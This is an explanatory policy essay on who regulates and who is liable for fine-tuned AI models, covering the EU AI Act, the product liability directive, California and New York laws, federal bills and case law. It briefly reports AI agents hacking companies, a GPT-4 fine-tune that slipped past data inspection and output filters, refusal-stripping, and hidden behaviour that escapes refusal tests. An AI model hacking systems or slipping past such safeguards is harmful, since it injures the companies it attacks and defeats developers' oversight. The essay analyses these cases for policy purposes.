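The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, and postponed the rules on high-risk systems. Its stated reasons are that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities. The postponement covers Article 25, so the new duties to cooperate do not apply yet. The amended *Article 113* gives the first of the high-risk dates below, and *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives both.

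| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duties of model providers, including modifiers above the threshold | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's powers to investigate and fine model providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that generate abusive intimate images | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for models already on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems with a listed purpose, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
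| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, according to the text of Article 111 in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Aviation authorities similarly let old aircraft meet older standards, and both exemptions can discourage improvements. A company can keep selling an unassessed recruitment tool indefinitely, but may have to bring it up to the Act's standard if it redesigns the tool to make it fairer.

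### Enforcement so far

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from model providers, test their models, order them to reduce risks and restrict access to a model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission can also recall a model, though this would not retrieve copies of an open-weight model that have already been downloaded. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that a recall was an option for extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

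Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. By mid-October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked other companies. Euronews first reported this in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and Constantin reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents. Both companies are original developers, and no reported case appears to involve a derivative model.

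That is unsurprising, because few modifiers meet the threshold and the AI Office is small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). National authorities will enforce most of the high-risk rules, and many are not ready. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would serve as their contact point, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026).

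The AI Office would probably learn of a dangerous derivative from a complaint. According to Gao, companies that build on a general-purpose model can report its provider for poor documentation, copyright breaches or weak security. But a company that bought the hospital supplier's model and found it unsafe could not report the supplier this way, because a company whose modifications fall below the threshold does not count as the model's provider.

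## American frontier AI laws and a proposed test for modifiers

The EU's AI Act gives few modifiers the duties of a model provider, and it is unclear how much responsibility the original developer has for their changes. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made the original developer responsible for nearly all such changes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and American lawmakers have since moved away from the idea.

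### California's vetoed bill

SB 1047 dealt with "critical harms", such as a weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack that does at least $500 million of damage. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million, according to Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024). A modifier who fine-tuned such a model became the developer of a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million.

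Below that level, the result was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer remained responsible for it. According to the law firm Foley (2024), derivatives in the July version included copies fine-tuned with less compute or altered in other ways after training. The California State Assembly's analysis defined fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights by exposing the model to additional data. Under that definition, a company that built an autonomous agent around unchanged weights would not have become the developer, however much it spent.

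The California Legislature's *SB 1047* barred developers from releasing a covered model or a derivative that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early draft treated a model as having a "hazardous capability" even if the capability would appear only after fine-tuning.

California's compute threshold was the same for every covered model, whereas the EU's rises with the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the EU threshold is more than five times what California's would have been. In 2024 California's compute condition was probably harder to meet than its cost condition. At the chip speed that the European guidelines assume, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 17 million hours on one Nvidia H100, or $34 million at an assumed $2 an hour. The $10 million floor would have mattered only once the price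 fell below about 60 cents an hour.

### The open-weight objection

Developers of open-weight models objected that they would be held responsible for strangers' changes, which they could neither see nor stop. The policy writer Dean Ball argued that an early version would "outlaw open models".

The bill's supporters replied on its campaign site, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, that anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning had no obligations, and that no agency could lower this figure. Modifiers also had to reach the threshold through their own spending, so adding a little training to a model that others had already fine-tuned heavily would not make someone a developer. The site's *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* added that developers could still release a covered model openly if they tested it and reasonably concluded that it was safe enough. Zvi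 Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, pointed out in *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* that most open models are derivatives, on which the bill placed no requirements. His *Guide to SB 1047* explains that the final version required only "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in American negligence law, and did not expect developers to prevent every harm.

These replies work well for modifiers but only partly for original developers. If someone who spends $9 million on fine-tuning has no obligations, the original developer has to anticipate what that person might do. No known safeguard reliably survives hostile fine-tuning, so an open-weight developer could show reasonable care mainly by showing that its model lacked dangerous abilities even without safeguards. OpenAI later produced evidence of this kind for gpt-oss, so "outlaw" was too strong. But the bill might well have prevented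 the open release of a model that did have such abilities, which supporters would describe as the bill's purpose and opponents as a ban.

In his veto message, Newsom objected instead that the bill judged models by their cost and size, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

### What the state laws count

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, calls SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law, according to *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. SB 53 has no category for derivative models, but it does count fine-tuning, in a way that excludes almost everyone except original developers.

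The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that a "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning and other modifications. However, the definition of a "frontier developer", which the legal site CounselStack reproduces, covers only a person who has used, or intends to use, that much compute to train the model. If one company trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another adds 2 × 10²⁵, the total exceeds the threshold, but neither company seems to be a frontier developer. A company that added 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to a much larger model would have been a developer under SB 1047 if it met the cost condition, but it isn't a frontier developer under SB 53.

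New York's RAISE Act originally covered some models made by "knowledge distillation", which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs so that it gains similar abilities. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, such a model was covered if its compute cost more than $5 million. But the duties applied only to companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute for such training. A large developer therefore could not have avoided the law by distilling its own model, but a start-up that distilled someone else's model would usually have been exempt.

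Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that removed the distillation rule and the cost thresholds. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the new definition of a frontier model copies California's almost word for word, and that fine-tuning could bring a model under the definition even if its first training run did not. This matters most to original developers, who often train their models much further before release. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* quotes the wording, which counts changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

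Both states reserve their heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The hospital supplier is far below all these thresholds, as is almost anyone else who fine-tunes a model.

### The federal bills

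The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, uses much the same definitions as the state laws. It places no duties on a modifier that uses less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but it does apply when an original developer makes its model available for others to change.

The bill defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples include releasing the weights and enabling a new way to fine-tune the model. The developer would have to publish a report, including the results of any risk assessment, before or when it makes the change. In the bill, the term refers mainly to the original developer's decision to open the model, not to what a customer later does with it. This is nearly the opposite of its meaning in the EU's rules on high-risk systems.

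This timing makes sense for open-weight models, because the developer can still decide not to release them. Under the bill, a new Commerce Department official would write more precise criteria within 180 days.

The emergency provisions fit derivatives less well. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier developer's work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If a small modifier had created the danger, the secretary could order the original developer to stop distributing the model but would apparently have no power over the modifier.

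The bill's incident rules would require developers to report any "unauthorized" modification of a frontier model's weights within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. Many licences forbid users to remove safeguards, so the bill, read literally, might require a developer to file a report each time it found a copy of its open-weight model with the safeguards removed.

Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two stronger proposals have joined it. Three House members published the outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that all three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block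 dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have displaced the central parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

The two newer proposals are less clear about how they would treat derivatives. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. The question matters most for the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If fine-tuned copies did not need their own approval, a licence for an open-weight model would in effect cover every version anyone later made from it. Requiring approval for each copy would leave the regulator with more derivatives than it could practically review one by one.

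### Three ways to assign responsibility

In their 2025 article, Williams and colleagues compare three approaches that a government could use alone or together. They write mainly about the EU and Britain, but American lawmakers face the same choice.

The most direct approach is to regulate modifiers. Regulators could then act against the person who made a dangerous change, and well-meaning modifiers would know what the law expected of them. Even light duties, such as registration, would help regulators understand who is modifying models and why.

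The main difficulty is the number of modifiers. Compliance costs are hardest on small firms, some of which would leave the market or ignore the rules. There may be too few experts to write and review so many safety cases, so the quality of the cases could fall. Some modifiers could not comply properly because they know too little about the original model or cannot inspect its weights.

Williams and colleagues would therefore regulate a modifier only if the change is likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level and if regulating the modifier, as well as the original developer, would meaningfully reduce that risk. The law would need some practical way to identify these cases. A good criterion would track risk, be easy to measure and hard to evade, and leave harmless changes alone. None of the obvious candidates does all of this:

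| Criterion | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Modifier's size or revenue | Easy to measure | Says little about risk |
| Compute used | Fairly easy to measure | Misses cheap removal of safeguards, and modifiers can stop just below the limit |
| Type of training data, such as texts on weapons | Closer to some dangers | Hard to separate from ordinary biology or chemistry |
| Control of the weights | Covers those best able to repair a fault | Misses changes through an API and may seem unfair to open models |
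| Gain in capability | Tracks some risks well | Requires tests after the change |

Governments could instead put the duties on original developers. These companies are fewer and richer than modifiers, and many already do some of what a law might require. They could test how dangerous their models become after modification, vet customers who want to fine-tune, and watch for training data about weapons. A law could also require extra checks before developers let customers fine-tune with more than, say, 10 per cent of the original compute. Or it could require the developer's safety case to include a "buffer" that leaves room for likely improvements by others.

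But the regulator might then have no power over a modifier who got past the developer's controls, which can happen even through an API. In one experiment that Williams and colleagues describe, a team secretly fine-tuned GPT-4 to follow harmful instructions, and neither inspection of the training data nor filters on inputs and outputs stopped them. A developer might also set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the parent company could not, unless the law held whoever controlled both companies responsible. Strict duties could lead developers to forbid useful changes or to store customers' conversations for long periods. Vetting and monitoring are mostly impractical for open-weight models.

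Some of the suggested duties would also require knowledge that developers lack. Williams and colleagues would like developers to specify "safe parameters" within which others can modify a model. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that could support such a guarantee. Developers can warn against changes they know to be dangerous, but it would be risky to treat all other changes as safe.

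The third approach adds no new duties and relies on voluntary guidance and tort law, which lets people sue for harm caused by carelessness. Guidance needs no legislation, and a government can use it to test rules before making them compulsory. It might also help modifiers press original developers for information. But many of the thousands of modifiers would never read it, and those who wanted to remove safeguards would ignore it. Tort law can deal with dangers that no rule-maker foresaw, but only after somebody has been hurt, and the injured person may struggle to find out how the model worked or who changed it.

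Williams and colleagues recommend that governments issue guidance now, and that any law on original developers require them to consider how others might modify their models. Meanwhile, they want regulators to investigate whether modified models have caused actual harm. If regulators find enough such cases, Williams and colleagues would extend the law to some modifiers.

This order helps avoid burdening small firms, but it depends on evidence that may never appear, partly because nobody has to record what was modified. A simple duty to keep the exact version in use and record the original model and the changes would make the recommended monitoring much more informative. Williams and colleagues describe a similar duty in European food law, which requires each business to know who supplied a product and who bought it.

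### The three-question test

For the point at which modifiers do need rules of their own, Williams and colleagues sketch a test with three questions:

1. Does the law already regulate the original model? If not, the modifier has no duties.
2. Has the modifier significantly altered the model's safeguards, either intentionally or knowingly?
3. Does the modifier have any other reason to believe that the change could have created an unacceptable risk?

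A modifier is covered if the answer is yes to the first question and to at least one of the other two. For the third question, regulators could publish warning signs, such as the original developer having explicitly warned against the change, the model having become much better at tasks used in a high-risk field, or the modifier having used a lot of compute. Williams and colleagues suggest starting with a very high compute threshold, for example 10 per cent of the compute that brings an original model under the law. With the American figure of 10²⁶ FLOP, that would be 10²⁵, a third of SB 1047's threshold.

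Modifiers covered by the test would have to register with the authority and describe the original model, their changes and their plans for the modified model. They would then have to show either that the changes did not raise risk to an unacceptable level, or that they had dealt with the risk, for instance by adding safeguards or confining the model to a restricted environment.

The test improves on a compute threshold because it covers someone who strips out safeguards for a few dollars. It might also exempt modifiers if the original developer had shown that the model could not pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards, so careful testing before release would spare thousands of people from registering.

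However, the test depends heavily on what modifiers know, which gives them a reason not to check for damage. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safeguards without anyone noticing. A modifier who finds such damage and releases the model anyway has knowingly altered the safeguards, but one who never tests can truthfully claim not to have known. The third question helps only if a regulator decides that the published research gives everyone who fine-tunes a model "reason to believe" that it may have become dangerous, in which case the test would cover nearly all of them. Requiring a short check of the model's refusals would remove the advantage of ignorance, though it would add a small duty for every modifier of a regulated model.

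The first question can also exclude too many models or too few. Williams and colleagues accept that somebody could turn a less advanced, unregulated model into a dangerous one, but they don't want to extend the law to models it wouldn't otherwise cover. Under the American threshold, the first question would exclude most of the models on Hugging Face. The EU already has some rules for far smaller general-purpose models, so the question would exclude very few there unless lawmakers limited it to models with systemic risk.

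### Three modifiers

Three invented cases show how the test might work in practice. In each, the original is an open-weight model that the law regulates.

The first modifier is a hobbyist who fine-tunes the model on Victorian novels so that it writes in their style. The hobbyist hasn't deliberately altered the safeguards, and writing like a Victorian novelist is not a high-risk capability. Even if the model has a trillion parameters and the novels contain two million tokens, the training takes only about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/800,000 of the suggested limit. The hobbyist therefore has no duties, which seems right, although the new version may refuse fewer harmful requests than the original. If friends report that it now explains how to make nerve gas and the hobbyist leaves it online, the answer to the second question arguably becomes yes.

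The second is a security firm that trains the model to find and exploit weaknesses in its clients' software. The original model refuses to write working attack code, so the firm trains it to comply. The firm is covered under both questions because it has knowingly altered a safeguard and hopes to make the model better at hacking. It must register but can keep the model. It might keep the weights on its own servers, give access only to named staff and log what they do. If its tests show hardly any improvement, as happened when OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss better at hacking, the firm could argue instead that the risk has not grown much. The regulator would still have to decide how large an improvement is "significant", which Williams and colleagues do not define.

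The third removes all the refusals and publishes the weights for anyone to download. This person is clearly covered unless the original developer has shown that the model is harmless without safeguards. Adding new safeguards would be pointless because the next user could remove them just as easily, and a model that anyone can download can't be kept in a restricted environment. For a model with dangerous abilities, the duty to show that the risk is acceptable therefore amounts to a ban on publishing a version without refusals.

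The test classifies these cases sensibly, but it works best on the security firm, which has an address, clients and a reputation to protect. The person who publishes the stripped model can use a false name and has little reason to register.

### Modifiers and developers abroad

New York's law applies to frontier models that developers deploy or operate in the state, wherever they trained them, so it can cover foreign developers. But a fine has little effect on someone the authorities cannot identify, or whose government will not help collect it.

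Rules on original developers have the same problem. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) describes Chinese companies as the global default for open-weight AI. An American firm that fine-tunes one of their models may get no safety case, list of dangerous modifications or answers to its questions from the developer. The firm would then struggle to show that its changes kept the model within the original developer's safety case, as the three-question test allows. A regulator could require the firm to test the finished model itself, much as the FDA expects of device makers. That would put more of the burden on the modifier and might lead some firms to choose models with better documentation.

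The Manhattan Institute proposes a legal safe harbour for open-weight models, to help American developers compete with Chinese ones. A safe harbour protects companies from certain legal claims if they meet set conditions. If those conditions included a worst-case test like OpenAI's, the safe harbour would reward developers for producing useful evidence. If it were easier to obtain, open-weight developers might have little responsibility for derivatives, and under a test like the modifier test above, most modifiers would have none until harm occurred.

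### What hosting sites could do

Most modifiers get open models from a small number of websites and cloud services, and many publish their own versions there. These businesses are easier to find than a modifier who uses a false name. Williams and colleagues include GitHub, Hugging Face, Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Azure in their map of the industry. They suggest governments could encourage such hosts to adopt guidance for modifiers, but leave the question of regulating the hosts to later research.

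European law already gives a similar role to sellers of chemicals that can be used in bombs, who must check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious purchases. Checking uploads would be more practical than vetting everyone who downloads a model, which would be excessive because most models are harmless and the downloads run into the millions. A site could require anyone who publishes a derivative to name the original model, run an automatic test of its refusals, and show the result on the download page. A short automatic test would be affordable, unlike a human examination of each derivative. For derivatives of regulated models, the site could also ask for a registration number like the one Chinese chatbots must display.

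The tests would miss models with deliberately hidden behaviour, and a poor score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because a small model may refuse no requests but be unable to give dangerous help. A site that removed every low-scoring model would delete much harmless work, including models made by researchers who study how safeguards fail. It would make more sense to remove only low-scoring derivatives of models with known dangerous abilities, and to let publishers appeal.

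Removing a stripped model from a download site would not affect existing copies. It could still limit use, because many people who would use such a model lack the skill to make one, and fewer of them would find it on an obscure site. But anyone who has downloaded the file can upload it again. A site can easily recognise an exact copy, but a quantized version would not match a list of banned files.

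## Who is liable when a modified product causes harm

Registration and checks on hosting sites may keep some dangerous models from reaching people. When a modified model does hurt someone, a court has to decide who pays, mostly under rules that judges and lawmakers developed for physical products.

In a negligence case, the injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. If the product was modified, the court can look at each party's conduct separately, asking whether the maker should have expected the change and whether the modifier should have tested it. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. But it is normally liable only for defects that existed when the product left its control, so its liability depends largely on when the defect arose.

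### The EU's new directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), will soon replace its 1985 law on defective products. The new directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The published text first gave the date as 9 December, but the Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected it.

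The Directive imposes strict liability and counts software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's machine or in the cloud. It treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. People can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost private data. Companies cannot claim, and discrimination or a breach of privacy is not by itself grounds for a claim.

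Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service commercially, counts as its manufacturer. If product-safety law already defines a substantial modification for that kind of product, courts use that definition. Otherwise, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create a new hazard, change an existing one or increase the risk. The test does not depend on how much compute the modification used, so fine-tuning that costs a few cents can qualify.

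Under the first condition, a developer that studies hostile fine-tuning before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, has foreseen it, so its careful risk assessment could help a modifier argue that the change was not substantial. This argument would rarely protect a business from liability, because the Directive also treats as a manufacturer anyone who develops a product or sells it under their own name. The hospital supplier would be liable on that ground alone. A hospital that fine-tuned a model for its own wards might also be liable, since the definition includes those who develop a product for their own use.

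It is less clear when a change is "outside the manufacturer's control". A change is within the manufacturer's control if it authorises or consents to the change. A developer that fine-tunes a customer's version through its own API has presumably done so, and if so, it cannot escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after release. For open-weight models, it is unclear whether the developer has consented. According to the Directive's recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to somebody connecting another product merely by making it technically possible or failing to forbid it. But many open licences expressly grant a right to modify. An injured person could call that consent, and the developer would reply that by letting anyone modify the model, it gave up control over the changes.

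A modifier who becomes a manufacturer through a substantial modification is not liable if it proves that the defect relates to a part of the product the modification did not affect. This defence works well for a refurbished washing machine with new bearings and an old, faulty door lock. Someone who has fine-tuned a model can seldom point to an unaffected part, because training on one subject can change answers on another. The best available proof would be showing that the original model makes the same mistake just as often.

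### Free models and older models

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who posts a derivative on Hugging Face is probably not liable under it. If a company builds that derivative into a product and sells it, the company is liable for the defects rather than the hobbyist.

The Directive may still cover a free download from a company, because it applies to products supplied commercially "in return for payment or free of charge". Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small Austrian businesses, thinks the business context probably matters more than the price, but is not sure. The same doubt applies to the open-weight models that large technology firms give away to attract customers. It is also unclear whether weights without the software that runs them are a product, since the Directive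 mentions AI systems but not models.

For the next few years, a single lawsuit may involve both the old and the new Directive. If the hospital supplier starts selling its product in January 2027 but built it on a model released in 2025, the new Directive covers the supplier's product and the old one probably still covers the original model. Lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product under the old Directive, so the original developer may be able to argue that its model was not a product, a defence the supplier lacks.

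### Easier proof

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence and, if necessary, to present it in a form that people can understand. If the defendant refuses to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

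The presumption that matters most for AI applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. One example in the recitals is having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

Manufacturers can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge at the time. This defence may not protect modifiers from liability for the stranger side effects of fine-tuning, because an hour of test questions will often reveal a fault that no theory predicted.

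### Which countries are ready

The Directive takes effect through national laws, due by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in August that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve more had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany has since finished too, as its parliament passed a law on 8 October. In Austria, Januschewsky found no government bill before parliament on 4 December. Other states may have acted since, but several will almost certainly be late. An injured person generally cannot sue a private company under a directive that their country has not turned into law.

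The national laws also differ slightly. Reed Smith notes that Finland does not allow the scientific-knowledge defence, while Germany keeps it for most products. It also notes that Finland and Sweden propose a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties" for easing the burden of proof.

The Commission also proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for the rules to be brought back, and the centre-right replied that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

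### American rules for altered products

In the United States, product liability is mainly state law. States usually start from the rule that a seller is strictly liable only if the product reaches the user without substantial change. *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice*, decided by New York's highest court in 1980, is the best-known case on the substantial-change defence. A factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine to suit its way of making beads, and a teenage worker's hand went through it. The court held that the manufacturer was not liable for a design defect if someone else had destroyed a key safety feature, even if the change was foreseeable.

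Other states are less forgiving of manufacturers. In *Soler v. Castmaster* (1984), New Jersey's supreme court held that a manufacturer could still be liable for an altered machine if the alteration was foreseeable and the original design had contributed to the injury. New York later softened its own position in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), in which a young shop worker lost his hand in a meat grinder after somebody had removed its guard. The court accepted that a manufacturer with a defence against a design claim might still have had a duty to warn people not to use the machine without its guard.

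Developers of open-weight models could cite *Robinson* in defending against a claim over a copy whose refusals someone else had removed. Under *Liriano*, however, they might be liable for releasing weights without warning that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards, since that risk is well known in the industry. A warning takes little effort to include, but it protects the patient only if the modifier acts on it.

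Under the component-supplier rule, a company whose product becomes part of another is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the company substantially took part in fitting it into the other product and this made that product defective. In *Zaza v. Marquess & Nell* (1996), a metalworking firm built a tank to a customer's specifications for a coffee-processing plant, where scalding water burned a worker. New Jersey's supreme court held that the firm had no duty to add safety devices to a tank that was not itself defective.

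A federal judge in Florida has applied the rule to AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide. The judge ruled in May 2025 that the app could be a product for some of the claims, and let the mother pursue Google as a component manufacturer because it had allegedly helped integrate its models into the app. The parties later settled, so no jury considered the theory. No reported American judgment seems to decide who is liable for a model that an outsider fine-tuned.

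### Builders, kit makers and the 1994 aviation act

Homebuilt aircraft show how these rules work when the final maker is an amateur. The aircraft's registration names the builder as manufacturer, but strict liability generally applies only to people in the business of selling such products. Someone who builds one aircraft and later sells it therefore mostly faces claims for negligence or for hiding a known fault, and can face them for as long as the aircraft flies.

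An aircraft kit maker is in business, so it can be strictly liable for a weak spar or a mistake in the instructions, but it has a good defence if the builder caused the problem. The singer John Denver died in 1997 in a second-hand Long-EZ. Its builder had put the fuel selector behind the pilot's shoulder instead of where the plans showed it, so the designer could hardly be blamed for its position.

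Kit makers and builders commonly ask buyers to sign a waiver. Courts in many states enforce waivers of liability for ordinary negligence but not for gross negligence. A waiver also offers little protection against claims by people who never signed it, including later owners, most passengers and anyone on the ground.

Makers of factory-built aircraft worried instead about lawsuits over old aircraft that had passed through many owners and workshops. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 bars most claims against the manufacturer of a small aircraft once 18 years have passed since the aircraft's first delivery. A new part starts its own 18-year period, but only for claims about that part. The Act does not protect manufacturers that misled the FAA, and people hurt on the ground can still sue. It probably covers homebuilts, since it applies to aircraft with any airworthiness certificate,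 but the 18-year period may never start if the builder never sells the aircraft, because there is no delivery.

The EU's Directive has a similar cut-off, normally ten years after a product reaches the market, but a substantial modification starts a new period for the whole modified product. That suits a fine-tuned model better than the American approach of timing each part separately, because a model has no separate parts to time.

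Production recovered somewhat after the Act. According to the manufacturers' association, American companies shipped 17,811 general aviation aircraft in 1978, 928 in 1994 and 2,816 in 2000. Cessna, which had stopped making small piston aircraft in 1986, started again. The Act probably helped, since Cessna had said it would return if Congress passed it. But the economy was also booming, and shipments in 2000 were still less than a sixth of the 1978 figure. Lawsuits were only one cause of the collapse, along with high interest rates, fuel prices and a glut of used aircraft.

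Helland and Tabarrok, in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), compared aircraft before and after they turned 18, the age at which the manufacturer could no longer be sued over an accident. Surprisingly, the chance of an accident fell, by roughly 14 per cent on one estimate. They argue that owners and pilots took more care when they could not expect compensation from the manufacturer.

Shielding AI developers from liability would not necessarily make their models safer. Pilots took more care under a similar shield because they were the ones who would crash, but a patient cannot make an AI-written discharge letter safer by being careful. Shielding the original developers might make modifiers more careful if it left the modifiers fully liable, but only if they could pay the damages.

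### American bills on modified AI

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product-liability law for AI and make developers strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous products. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* says the only exception is harm from a substantial modification. A deployer (roughly, whoever uses or operates the system) that made such a modification would count as a developer, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*.

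The bill, as published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, defines a substantial modification as a deliberate change that alters the product's purpose, function, design or use and that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. Very little ordinary fine-tuning would qualify. A developer that sells a fine-tuning service has authorised its customers' changes, and one that publishes weights under a licence allowing modification would struggle to claim that it anticipated none. The bill might therefore leave original developers with most of the liability for derivatives, which is close to what opponents of California's SB 1047 feared.

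The proposed AI LEAD Act would also let deployers ask a court to dismiss the case against them if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems*. This would help small companies but give them less reason to test their changes. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*.

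The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act*, a bill from February 2026, uses a simpler test for liability. A deployer that makes a "material and substantial change" to a product would be liable as a developer for harm from that product, whether or not the original developer expected the change. Courts would have to decide what "substantial" means for a model.

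In October, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. The same month, a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

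### What model licences can do

Original developers use open-weight licences to try to avoid liability for modified versions. The Apache 2.0 licence, which OpenAI used for gpt-oss, provides the model "as is", disclaims warranties and most liability, and requires modifiers to mark the files they have changed. Meta's Llama licence also requires users to indemnify Meta (cover its costs) if their use of the model leads a third party to sue.

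These terms bind the modifier who accepted them but not a patient who has never heard of the licence, just as a kit aircraft buyer's waiver does not bind a farmer whose barn the aircraft hits. The EU's Directive explicitly forbids contracts that limit liability towards the injured person, and the AI LEAD Act would make similar terms unenforceable.

Licences still affect who pays in the end. Under the Directive, a company that has compensated the victim can try to recover the money from others who were liable, and how much it recovers depends on national law and contracts. A company that builds a small firm's software into a larger product can also agree not to seek this money from the firm. The hospital supplier, if it is small enough, could ask for this when selling to a maker of patient-record systems. It is unlikely to get an indemnity from the original developer, whose licence instead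 requires the supplier to indemnify the developer.

### A weekly drug taken daily

Suppose the hospital supplier's fine-tuned model drafts a letter for a patient who takes methotrexate for arthritis. The model writes the dose as once a day instead of the once a week in the doctor's notes, and a busy doctor signs the letter. The patient follows it and becomes seriously ill. The supplier blames the original model, but the original developer says its model copied doses correctly until it was fine-tuned.

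Both might first argue that a letter is information and not a product. The EU's highest court accepted a similar argument in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper's health tip that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), an American appeals court refused to hold the publisher of a mushroom guide strictly liable after two readers ate poisonous mushrooms, but it suggested that software that fails to do its job might be different. The new Directive treats the software as a product but excludes information, so the patient would claim that the program, not the letter, was defective.

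In the EU, the patient can then largely ignore this dispute. The supplier sold the finished product under its own name, so it is treated as the manufacturer, and a manufacturer is liable for the components it builds in as well as for its own work. The supplier may be unable to argue that the defect was in a part unaffected by its changes, because that defence is for those who modify someone else's product, and the supplier may instead have made a new product that contains a model. The doctor's carelessness does not reduce the supplier's liability to the patient. The patient can also sue the original developer and, if both companies are liable, can collect the full amount from either.

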